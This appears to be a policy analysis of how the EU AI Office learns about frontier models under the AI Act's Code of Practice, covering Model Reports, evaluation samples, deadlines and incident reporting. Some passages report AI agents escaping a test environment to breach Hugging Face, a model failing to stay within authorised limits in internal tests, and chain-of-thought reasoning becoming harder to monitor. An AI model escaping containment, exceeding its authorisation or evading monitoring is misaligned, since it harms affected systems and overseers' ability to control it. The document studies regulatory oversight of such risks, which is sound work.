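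It is particularly important to separate the person who monitors risk from the people who build and sell the models, because a head of product who has promised customers a release date has an interest in a low risk estimate. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The AI Office can see from the Framework whether the company has separated these roles.

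The Framework must also explain whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to proceed, and by what process. Some companies include a "marginal-risk" clause in their Frameworks, which reserves the option of going ahead with a risky model if a rival has already released something comparable. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

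The argument for these clauses has some merit, because withholding a model may achieve little if anyone can already use another one to plan an attack. But if every Framework had such a clause, one company's careless release could loosen every other company's limits. A second model can also add risk, for instance because a criminal banned by one company can switch to the other's model. The Code allows a company to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, and makes no express exception for what competitors do.

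### The model and its intended behaviour

Measure 7.1 covers the basic description of the model that a notification lacks. The company describes the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and on what data, and how the model differs from the company's other models.

The company must also describe the model's current and expected uses, including any in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. AI companies increasingly use their models for such work, sometimes before release. The AI Office could learn from this part of the report that a model had written training code for its successor or graded the successor's safety tests. A flaw in the first model could then affect the second, which compute figures would not show.

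A model often exists in several versions with different safeguards. A company may offer the public a version that refuses most hacking requests and give vetted security firms another that accepts them. The Model Report has to describe the versions and how their risks differ, so that the AI Office can check whether the company tested the relevant one. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard public releases. They have less consistently covered trusted-access programmes, which give selected users more capable or less restricted versions.

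Finally, the company specifies how it intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to help with. The company also supplies the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. With these, the AI Office can tell whether a model that helps someone write malicious software, for example, is misbehaving or doing what its developer intended.

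### Why the company considers the risk acceptable

Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The justification has to include a safety margin in case the assessment is too optimistic. The model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, or users may find a way around the safeguards.

The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it might write that the risk is acceptable as long as nobody has found a reliable way past its filters. This may be the most useful part of the report for a small regulator, because if researchers later publish such a way, the AI Office can see that the justification has failed without repeating the company's analysis.

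The last item describes how the company made the decision, including whether and how outsiders, such as external evaluators, influenced it. If an evaluator warned against a release and the company went ahead anyway, the AI Office should be able to see this and ask why. A notification that the company sends before training the model cannot contain such a decision.

### Test results, samples and safeguards

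Measure 7.3 requires the evidence behind the justification, and is by far the longest of the five.

The company first estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can use numbers, but words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" are enough. More helpfully, it must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have done all they can to bring out its abilities. A large difference means that the decision to release the model depends on the safeguards, so the AI Office should look at those most closely. If the difference is small because the model cannot do much harm even without safeguards, the Office can spend its time elsewhere.

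The company then reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It explains what the tasks were, how it ran and scored them, how it tried to get the best performance out of the model, and how the scores compare with those of people and of other versions of the model. The company decides which results are relevant, but it is not supposed to leave out a relevant one because it looks bad.

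For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It must also supply any run that would change how a reader understands a risk. The AI Office can ask for more random samples later. The samples help the Office check whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because, for example, the test software crashed.

The report also describes the resources that testers had, including time and access to the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time to design, run and analyse the evaluations for most risks and methods.

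The company lists all its safety measures and their limitations. One such limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The company also names the attackers it wants to keep out and explains how its security measures would do this. It does not have to protect a model if anyone can already download the parameters of a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

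Lastly, the company describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ in their capabilities and what new safeguards it plans. Like the forecasts in the Framework, this gives the AI Office early information about models that do not exist yet. The plans should also be consistent with those forecasts. If a company plans to spend the next six months training its model on hacking tasks, but forecasts that it will not reach the next cyber tier for three years, the Office has reason to ask about the mismatch.

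### An invented entry for cyber risk

Suppose the company from the invented training run has finished its model and tested it for cyber risk. Its Framework uses a tier like METR's. A shortened entry could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk scenario | A criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks |
| Risk tier | The model solves 50% of challenges that take an expert about eight hours |
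| Safety margin | The company acts as if the model had reached the tier at 40% |
| Evaluation | 40 challenges of this length, one attempt at each, without safeguards |
| Score | 14 solved, or 35% |
| Risk estimate | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| Decision | Acceptable, with refusal training, filters and monitoring for misuse |
| The justification fails if | A new test gives 40% or more, or users can reliably bypass the filters |

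The decision follows from the company's rules, since 35% is below 40%. But a reader at the AI Office could challenge most of the steps that led to it.

With only 40 challenges, luck has a large effect on the score. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%, so the result is compatible with a model right at the tier. The safety margin of ten percentage points is smaller than this uncertainty. If the model had solved two more challenges, it would have scored 40% and the company would have had to treat the tier as reached.

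The model also had only one attempt at each challenge. If attempts were independent, two attempts would give it a 1 − 0.65² = 58% chance of solving a challenge, well above the tier. The real gain would be smaller, because some challenges will be beyond the model however often it tries. But a criminal group can often try again, and the Code requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. The company would therefore have to explain why it allowed only one attempt.

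Next, the reader can look at the samples. Suppose a software fault had spoiled six of the 40 runs, and the company had counted all six as failures. If the company reran those six challenges and the model solved two, the score would again reach 40%. The chance that five random samples include at least one spoiled run is about 58%, so the reader could easily miss the problem. With 20 samples, the chance would be about 99%. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore very useful, provided somebody has time to read them.

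Some objections to a test score would point towards less risk. Test challenges often have no defenders who notice an intrusion and shut it down, so a score of 35% may overstate what the model could do in a real hospital network. The company could reasonably argue this in its defence if it had some evidence.

The tier is the hardest step to challenge. The AI Office can ask why the company set the limit at a 50% success rate when an attacker with a thousand possible targets might be happy with 20%, and the company has to justify its choice. But no number of samples would settle the question, because the answer depends on how much risk the company thinks the public should accept.

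### Reports from outside evaluators

Companies benefit from good results in their own tests, so the Code generally requires them to also use independent external evaluators. Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and explain why the company chose them. The AI Office can then check whether the evaluators agree with the company's assessment.

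A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one it has already assessed as safe, or if it could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company must explain in the report which exception applies, so the AI Office can tell whether it tried to find evaluators.

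It is not obvious which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The Code rules out evaluators that depend financially on the company, but evaluation is a small field with few possible clients. The AI Office has held a workshop on this question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Governments can also limit the choice of evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American bodies had access. The institute's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at release. If this included customers, Anthropic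 had presumably not yet placed the model on the EU market and did not owe the AI Office a Model Report for it. But the Code does not require evaluators to be European, so a later report on such a model could be based entirely on American tests, though the AI Office would know who ran them.

### Changes beyond a single model

Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the overall risk landscape. Its examples include a new way of improving models, a much more efficient architecture and better techniques for training a model across many locations.

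Such information would help the AI Office judge its rules. If a new architecture halved the compute needed for a given level of ability, for example, some new models would fall below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP despite being as capable as earlier models that exceeded it. But these discoveries are among a company's most valuable secrets. A company will be tempted to describe them as briefly as possible, and the AI Office may not know enough to notice what is missing.

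The Code's other example is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. The chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and companies monitor it for signs that the model is planning something it should not do. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

If a company includes a finding like this in a Model Report, the AI Office can ask which of the company's safeguards depend on reading the model's reasoning. METR's example Framework requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought, among other safeguards, before a company lets staff use a model capable of sabotaging its safety work. A company with such a Framework would have to replace the monitoring if it stopped working. The Office could also ask other companies whether they had seen the same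 change in their models, which no single company is in a position to do.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Many models above the compute threshold are well behind the frontier, and a full assessment of each would cost a lot of effort for little benefit. The Code therefore has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for biological risk and fail to qualify for cyber risk. It must meet three conditions:

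- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the company's own, and must have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

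If a model qualifies, the company does not need to use outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access after the release. Some duties to update the report and publish a summary also no longer apply. The company must still send a Model Report explaining how both models meet the conditions.

The idea is sensible, but the conditions leave some room for error. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if the AI Office has never received a report on it. Small increases can also add up. If each new model is 2% more capable than the last and serves as the reference for the next, the fifth new model is about 10% more capable than the original. Always comparing with the original would avoid this, but the Code does not seem to require it. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of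 the assessment it skipped.

The Code also reduces the work in other ways. It lets a company cover several models in one Model Report if a reader could not understand the assessment of one without the others, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, a copy of the text by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps (the next size up) may give less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, and can make a single board member, instead of a committee, mainly responsible for overseeing risk.

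Few small firms can afford to train a model above the threshold, so these rules may rarely apply. When they do, the AI Office could receive less detail from a company that has fewer people to catch its mistakes. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous from a company with 100 employees as from a larger one.

### Companies set their own limits

The main weakness of both documents is that each company decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose a second company sets its cyber tier at 80% on the same eight-hour challenges. A model that solves 60% would exceed the first company's tier but not the second's. The second company could therefore release it with fewer safeguards, and both Frameworks could still meet the Code's formal requirements.

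A company may update its Framework, and could raise a tier shortly before a release. But it has to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version, so it could not easily do this unnoticed. When the Code came out, the Georgetown University think tank CSET accepted that companies choose their own limits, but went a little too far in arguing that they cannot adjust them to suit a particular release because they have to define them in advance (CSET, 2025).

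GovAI objects that results are hard to compare across companies. Companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk, and they use different methods, baselines and formats, so two scores may be of little use for judging which model is more dangerous. The AI Office is well placed to see these differences because it receives reports from several companies, but it would have to work out for itself how to convert one company's results into another's.

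Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, takes the criticism further. She argues that companies decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. For signatories, part of this seems too strong, since the Code requires them to justify their acceptance criteria and describe how they decided to proceed. But she has a point about when to stop testing, because a Model Report must show how much time the testers had, but no measure specifically requires the company to explain why it stopped when it did.

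Defenders of the Code can reply that although companies choose their own risk limits, they must justify those limits and their decisions to the AI Office, and supply raw samples that let it check the results. This improves on earlier practice. In 2025, CSET noted that almost no AI company had defined what level of risk it considered acceptable, which left companies free to decide at the moment of release.

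The reply works well for questions of measurement but less well for the choice of limit. In the invented entry, the AI Office could use the samples and the test description to show that a score of 35% was unreliable. If a company clearly explains why it accepts a model that solves almost half of the challenges, the Office can disagree, but the Code gives it no common limit to cite and no common test for comparing companies.

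## Who submits the reports, and when

Only companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter have promised to send the AI Office a Framework and Model Reports, so how much the Office learns about a model, and how early, depends partly on which company developed it.

### The companies that have signed

By early September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the current list on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company has promised the AI Office the same Framework and Model Reports as the others, but must show in some other way that it follows the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

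The number of signatories seems to have fallen since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures. The Commission does not explain the difference on its page. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the Commission also warns that some signatories may not appear on the page immediately.

Many of the companies on the list may never have to submit a Model Report. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code allows a company that has no systemic-risk model, and does not intend to develop one, to sign the safety chapter and specify which of its other models it will apply the chapter to. A signature therefore doesn't prove that a company has a model above the threshold.

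In a statement published alongside the *Code of Practice*, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the chapter covers. xAI's Grok-3 is also covered if Epoch AI's estimate for it is right. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI also develop large models, but the Commission has not said whether any of those models are covered. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

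### The companies that have not signed

Meta announced in the summer of 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and it was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Three major Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

If such a company places a model with systemic risk on the EU market without following a code of practice or a harmonised standard, Article 55(2) requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission expects the company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its obligations. It suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code. For example, a company that does not use outside evaluators could list this as a gap and explain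 that a separate internal team repeats all its tests. The AI Office could then ask about this arrangement, and might still find it inadequate.

A good gap analysis could contain much of what is in a Framework, but its timing is much less certain. On its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission asks non-signatories to report how they "intend to comply", which suggests that the gap analysis should come early. But neither this page nor the FAQ sets a date for it, or mentions an equivalent of the Model Report that would be due with each new model.

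The Commission plans to fill the gap with requests for information and for access to models. It warns that non-signatories may receive more of these requests throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. For signatories, the Office will concentrate on whether they follow the Code, which the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) presents as a lighter burden. The prospect of more requests gives companies a reason to sign, but how strong a reason depends on the Office's capacity to send requests and study the answers. Signatories' reports have due dates and don't depend on the Office asking for them.

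Since the Code is voluntary, a signatory could also withdraw shortly before a release to avoid sending a report. It would then have to show compliance in another way, and the withdrawal would probably attract the AI Office's attention. The Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the updated text, so a company could presumably decline any stricter deadlines in the new version.

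A company can sign the Code at any time. The AI Office said that, because the Code was new, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That reason will be less convincing for a company that signs in 2027.

### From notification to release

A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Framework is confirmed once it has passed the signatory's own approval process. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. The Model Report is due by the time the signatory places the model on the market.

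Suppose a company notifies the Commission of its first model with systemic risk on 1 February 2027 and releases it in the EU on 3 May. Leaving aside public holidays, the latest dates are:

| Date in 2027 | What is due |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The company notifies the Commission |
| Monday 1 March | It confirms its Framework |
| Monday 8 March | The AI Office has access to the Framework |
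| Monday 3 May | The company releases the model, and the Model Report is due |
| Monday 24 May | The full Model Report is due if the company may use the 15-day extension |
| Wednesday 3 November | The first six-monthly update is due, if the company delivered the report on 3 May |

The AI Office would have the Framework eight weeks before the release. The two-week rule makes no difference here, because it would only require the company to confirm its Framework by 19 April. It becomes the stricter rule when a company notifies less than six weeks before the release, which could happen if it realised late that its model would pass the threshold. If the company had notified on 12 April, the four-week rule would have given it until 10 May, after the release. The two-week rule would still require it to confirm the Framework by 19 April, and the AI Office would have access by 26 April, a week before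 the release.

The eight weeks are also less useful when the company already has a Framework. The Framework covers the whole company, so the same text can serve for the next model, and the AI Office may receive nothing new in March. The company must assess the Framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. If the Framework needs changes, the company must update it without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

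The assessment must record any cases in which the company did not follow its Framework, and why. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office its Framework and any updates, but does not expressly require it to send the assessment. If a company skipped a test that its Framework called for, and saw no need to change the Framework, the AI Office might not find out unless it asked.

Companies submit these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging files. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security laws require them, and makes no such exception for the Framework. If the US government restricted what American companies may say about a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, the AI Office would still receive their Model Reports on time, but parts of the section it most needed might be missing.

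### The 15-day extension

To make it easier to place the model on the market, a signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The Code does not define good faith or describe how the Office should decide, so it is unclear whether the signatory has to ask beforehand.

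The interim report must contain the company's reasons for accepting the risks and any changes to the overall risk landscape. It can leave out the full test results, the random samples and the reports from outside evaluators. In the invented entry for cyber risk, the company would have to explain on release why it considered the risk acceptable and how large its safety margin was. But the AI Office might have to wait until 24 May to see how the company had scored the 40 challenges, or to find out that a software fault had spoiled some of the runs.

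The extension applies only to delivering the report. The company must still complete its full risk assessment before the release, so in principle it already has the evidence while it writes the report. The AI Office could therefore ask for the raw results in the meantime.

### Updates after the release

If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the signatory must send an updated Model Report at least every six months. The Code does not specify when the six months begin. Counting from the last report seems most natural, in which case a company that delivered its report on 24 May would have until 24 November to send the first update.

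There are three exceptions. The company does not have to send the update if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report;
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

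For example, a company that planned to release a better model on 25 November could skip the update due on 3 November. This is reasonable because the AI Office would soon receive a report on the new model. If the release were delayed until January, the exception would presumably no longer apply, but the Code sets no new date for the missed update.

The six-monthly update must include the results of a full risk assessment, though the company may reuse any parts that are still appropriate. To allow 20 business days for new tests and meet the November deadline, the company would have to start them by about 6 October. If ten providers each had two models that needed regular updates, the AI Office would have to read 40 updates a year, or about one every nine days, in addition to the reports on new models.

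Some events require an earlier update. The general test is whether the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives several examples:

- one of the conditions under which the company said its justification would fail has come about;
- the model has become materially more capable, or will, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers;
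- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Under the fourth example, a company may have to update its report because of an incident involving another company's model. If a criminal group used a competitor's model to shut down a hospital, and the company's own model had similar abilities and safeguards, the company could no longer simply rely on its old estimate that such an attack was unlikely.

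The company must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. But if the company causes the change itself, by offering users an upgrade that requires a new Model Report, it must complete the assessment and the update before it makes the upgrade available. It still has five business days after confirming the update to give the AI Office access. If it confirmed the update and released the upgrade on Monday 5 July, the Office might not see the report until 12 July, or until 2 August with the 15-day extension.

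### When a new release is legally an old model

The weaker deadline for updates could apply to many releases that companies present as new models. As with notifications, the European Commission counts all versions that a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if they have new names. It chose this rule because it is hard to say how much additional training makes a new model. Since a company places a model on the market only once, the Model Report for the second version would be an update to the first report.

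The AI Office could argue that a major new version needs its own report by release day, because the Code's glossary allows "model" to mean a particular version where the context requires it. But under the Code, signatories are also to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance, which makes that argument harder to make.

The same rule affects models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that a new release may still fall under the 2027 deadline if it comes from an older pre-training run. Outsiders often cannot tell which releases qualify, because companies rarely publish enough about how they trained a model.

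According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a provider does not have to retrain an older model if this is not feasible, but it must disclose and justify any gaps in its information. A Model Report on an older model may therefore be less complete than one on a new model, even if both are equally capable.

### Release without approval

The Code does not require a company to wait for the AI Office's approval, or even for an answer, before releasing a model. In the example, the Office has 13 weeks between the notification and the release to read the Framework and ask the company what it plans to test, but it may not receive the test results and the final justification until release day.

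If the AI Office needed 20 business days to study a Model Report, the period the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, it would finish on 31 May, four weeks after the release. If the company used the full extension, the AI Office would finish on 21 June, seven weeks after the release.

How much this matters depends on how the company releases the model. If users can reach it only through the company's servers, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model after the AI Office finds a mistake. This wouldn't undo any harm from the first few weeks, but the report could still prevent further harm. If the company lets anyone download the model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies, so a report that arrives on release day comes too late to affect the most important decision, which is whether to release the parameters at all.

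There is a reasonable case for not requiring approval. Companies often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so a report written two months earlier might describe a different model. An approval system would also need many more technical staff, or it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. But these arguments do not rule out a short waiting period. If the full report had to reach the AI Office even ten business days before a release, the Office could at least check the highest-risk results and raise an objection while the company could still act on it. Signatories may send a report early, but the Code gives them no particular reward for it.

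### Models used only inside a company

Under the Code, a signatory must start assessing a model's risks before it has to report on them. It may proceed with developing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable, but the Model Report is not due until it places the model on the market.

Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. The European Commission says it does "at least" if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. An unreleased model that checks every answer from a chatbot sold in the EU would probably meet the first condition, and one that decides which European users to ban would probably meet the second. A model that only helps researchers in California plan experiments would probably meet neither.

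It is harder to classify a model that writes much of the code for a European product, or produces the training data for the next public model. Without the model, the company might have taken longer to build the product, but it could argue that its engineers would still have built it. The words "at least" allow the Commission to include further cases.

The Act also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company probably could not use this exclusion for a model it had planned to sell, even if only its researchers ended up using it.

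Tying the full report to a release is practical because a release has a clear date, while an unfinished model can change every week. But some of the risks the Code covers can arise before release. A thief could steal the parameters of an unreleased model, or the model could sabotage the company's research while only employees have access to it. Signatories must protect against both, but the AI Office may not see a full account of how they do so until later.

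OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of these rules. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

If GPT-6.1 Astra comes from its own pre-training run, OpenAI probably does not have to submit a Model Report for it, unless using the model internally counts as placing it on the EU market. OpenAI would still have had to notify the Commission if it intended the model for the EU and knew it would exceed the compute threshold. The AI Office could therefore know that the model exists without receiving the test results that led OpenAI to hold it back.

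The answer may be different if OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra by training GPT-6 Astra further, as the name suggests, because the Commission would then treat them as the same model. If GPT-6 Astra is on the EU market, OpenAI has to keep its Model Report up to date, and the report must describe the versions that are available "and/or used". A shelved version that employees still used would seem to belong in the next update. OpenAI could argue that a version without outside users does not undermine its reasons for releasing the earlier one, and it might then have until the next six-monthly deadline to report it.

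Even if the two models are separate, the tests could suggest that OpenAI had underestimated a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, the public model. OpenAI would then have to update that model's report within a reasonable time.

Several facts that would help settle the matter do not seem to be public:

- whether the two models share a pre-training run;
- how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-6.1 Astra;
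- whether OpenAI had planned to release it in the EU;
- whether employees still use it, and for what;
- whether OpenAI has told the AI Office about the model or the tests.

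## Serious incident reports and documents supplied on request

The AI Office can learn about a model in two other ways, even if the model never goes on sale. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without being asked, and they must keep technical documents ready in case the Office requests them.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

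Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a guide to the subject, an incident with an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it results, even indirectly, in:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

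The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, which are finished products, but Article 55 applies to the developers of the underlying models. The definition still works if a medical chatbot recommends a dose that kills a patient, because the chatbot is a system. The developer of its model would probably have to report the death. The definition fits less well if thieves copy the parameters of an unreleased model. The AI Office would clearly want to know about the theft, but no product has malfunctioned, and it might be months before anyone is hurt.

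It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. A power cut that paralysed a city for two days might not count as a disruption of infrastructure, because it was reversible. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems, but the draft does not cover the duty to report incidents with general-purpose models. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code also leaves the reporting criteria open.

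### The Code's deadlines

The *Code of Practice* gives signatories fixed deadlines for a first report, which they may miss only in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
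| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely. Weekends presumably count, because the Code sets these deadlines in days and many others in business days. A provider that has not signed the Code only has to report without "undue delay".

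The second row goes beyond the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A breach could still meet that definition, for instance if it seriously harmed property. But the Code's examples include the theft of parameters, which often would not meet it. The Code is therefore more naturally read as a promise to report all serious breaches within five days, not only those that meet the Act's definition. A signatory that did not report a serious breach might break this commitment without breaking the law.

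Counting the deadline from when companies learn of an incident is fair to them, since they can't report what they don't know, but it also gives them a reason not to look too hard. The Code counters this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. Even so, a hospital that finds malicious software on its network may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

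### What the reports contain

The first report covers seven items: when the incident happened, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't know something yet, it has to say so.

As long as the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must add two items:

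- a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
- any patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses.

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The Code does not require companies to report near misses separately. They appear in an incident report only if they seem connected to an incident that did happen. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that a near miss can also oblige a company to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report. The AI Office might learn of the near miss that way, but later.

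The Commission published a template for incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that companies have to collect evidence before anything happens because, by the time they learn of an incident, they may have lost or overwritten the information about what led up to it. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years.

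The Code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", because companies may worry that a report will look like one. This statement doesn't give them immunity, and the Commission could still use a frank root cause analysis to help build a case against them.

### The Hugging Face breach and the five-day deadline

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the likely cause was its own agents, which had escaped the environment where it was testing their cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says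 Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

If the five days began on 20 July, the first report was due on Saturday 25 July. On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He did not describe its contents, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered the seven items. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident to the AI Office. OpenAI seems to have met the deadline, if the notification Regnier confirmed was the report.

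The starting date could be disputed. If OpenAI already had good reason to suspect its agents on 17 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, the deadline was arguably 22 July. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle this.

The later deadlines depend on when the incident counts as resolved. If that was when OpenAI stopped the agents, say on 21 July, the final report was due by 19 September. If it was only when OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in its testing, the final report might be due much later, and a company that filed its first report on 25 July would have owed an update by 22 August.

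### Whether the duty covers a model under test

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market or enters service, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty.

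The argument has some force, since OpenAI meant to run the test in isolation and the exception for real-world testing was presumably meant for deliberate trials. However, Swissinfo reported that two models were involved, an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. It is hard to see why an exclusion for the time before release should cover a model that people could already buy.

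The Act's recitals also support a wider duty. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A Commission official has taken a similar view, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article relaying Euronews reporting. The official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and the escape affects the EU market.

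Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The obvious problem case would be an incident involving only an unreleased model. If the model came from the same pre-training run as one on the market, the Commission would treat the two as one model, so the exclusion would probably not help the company. If it came from a new run, the company could argue that the law did not yet apply.

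The Code reduces this uncertainty for signatories, because they have promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But the promise is voluntary, and it would be odd if the duty to report an escaped model depended on whether its developer had signed the Code.

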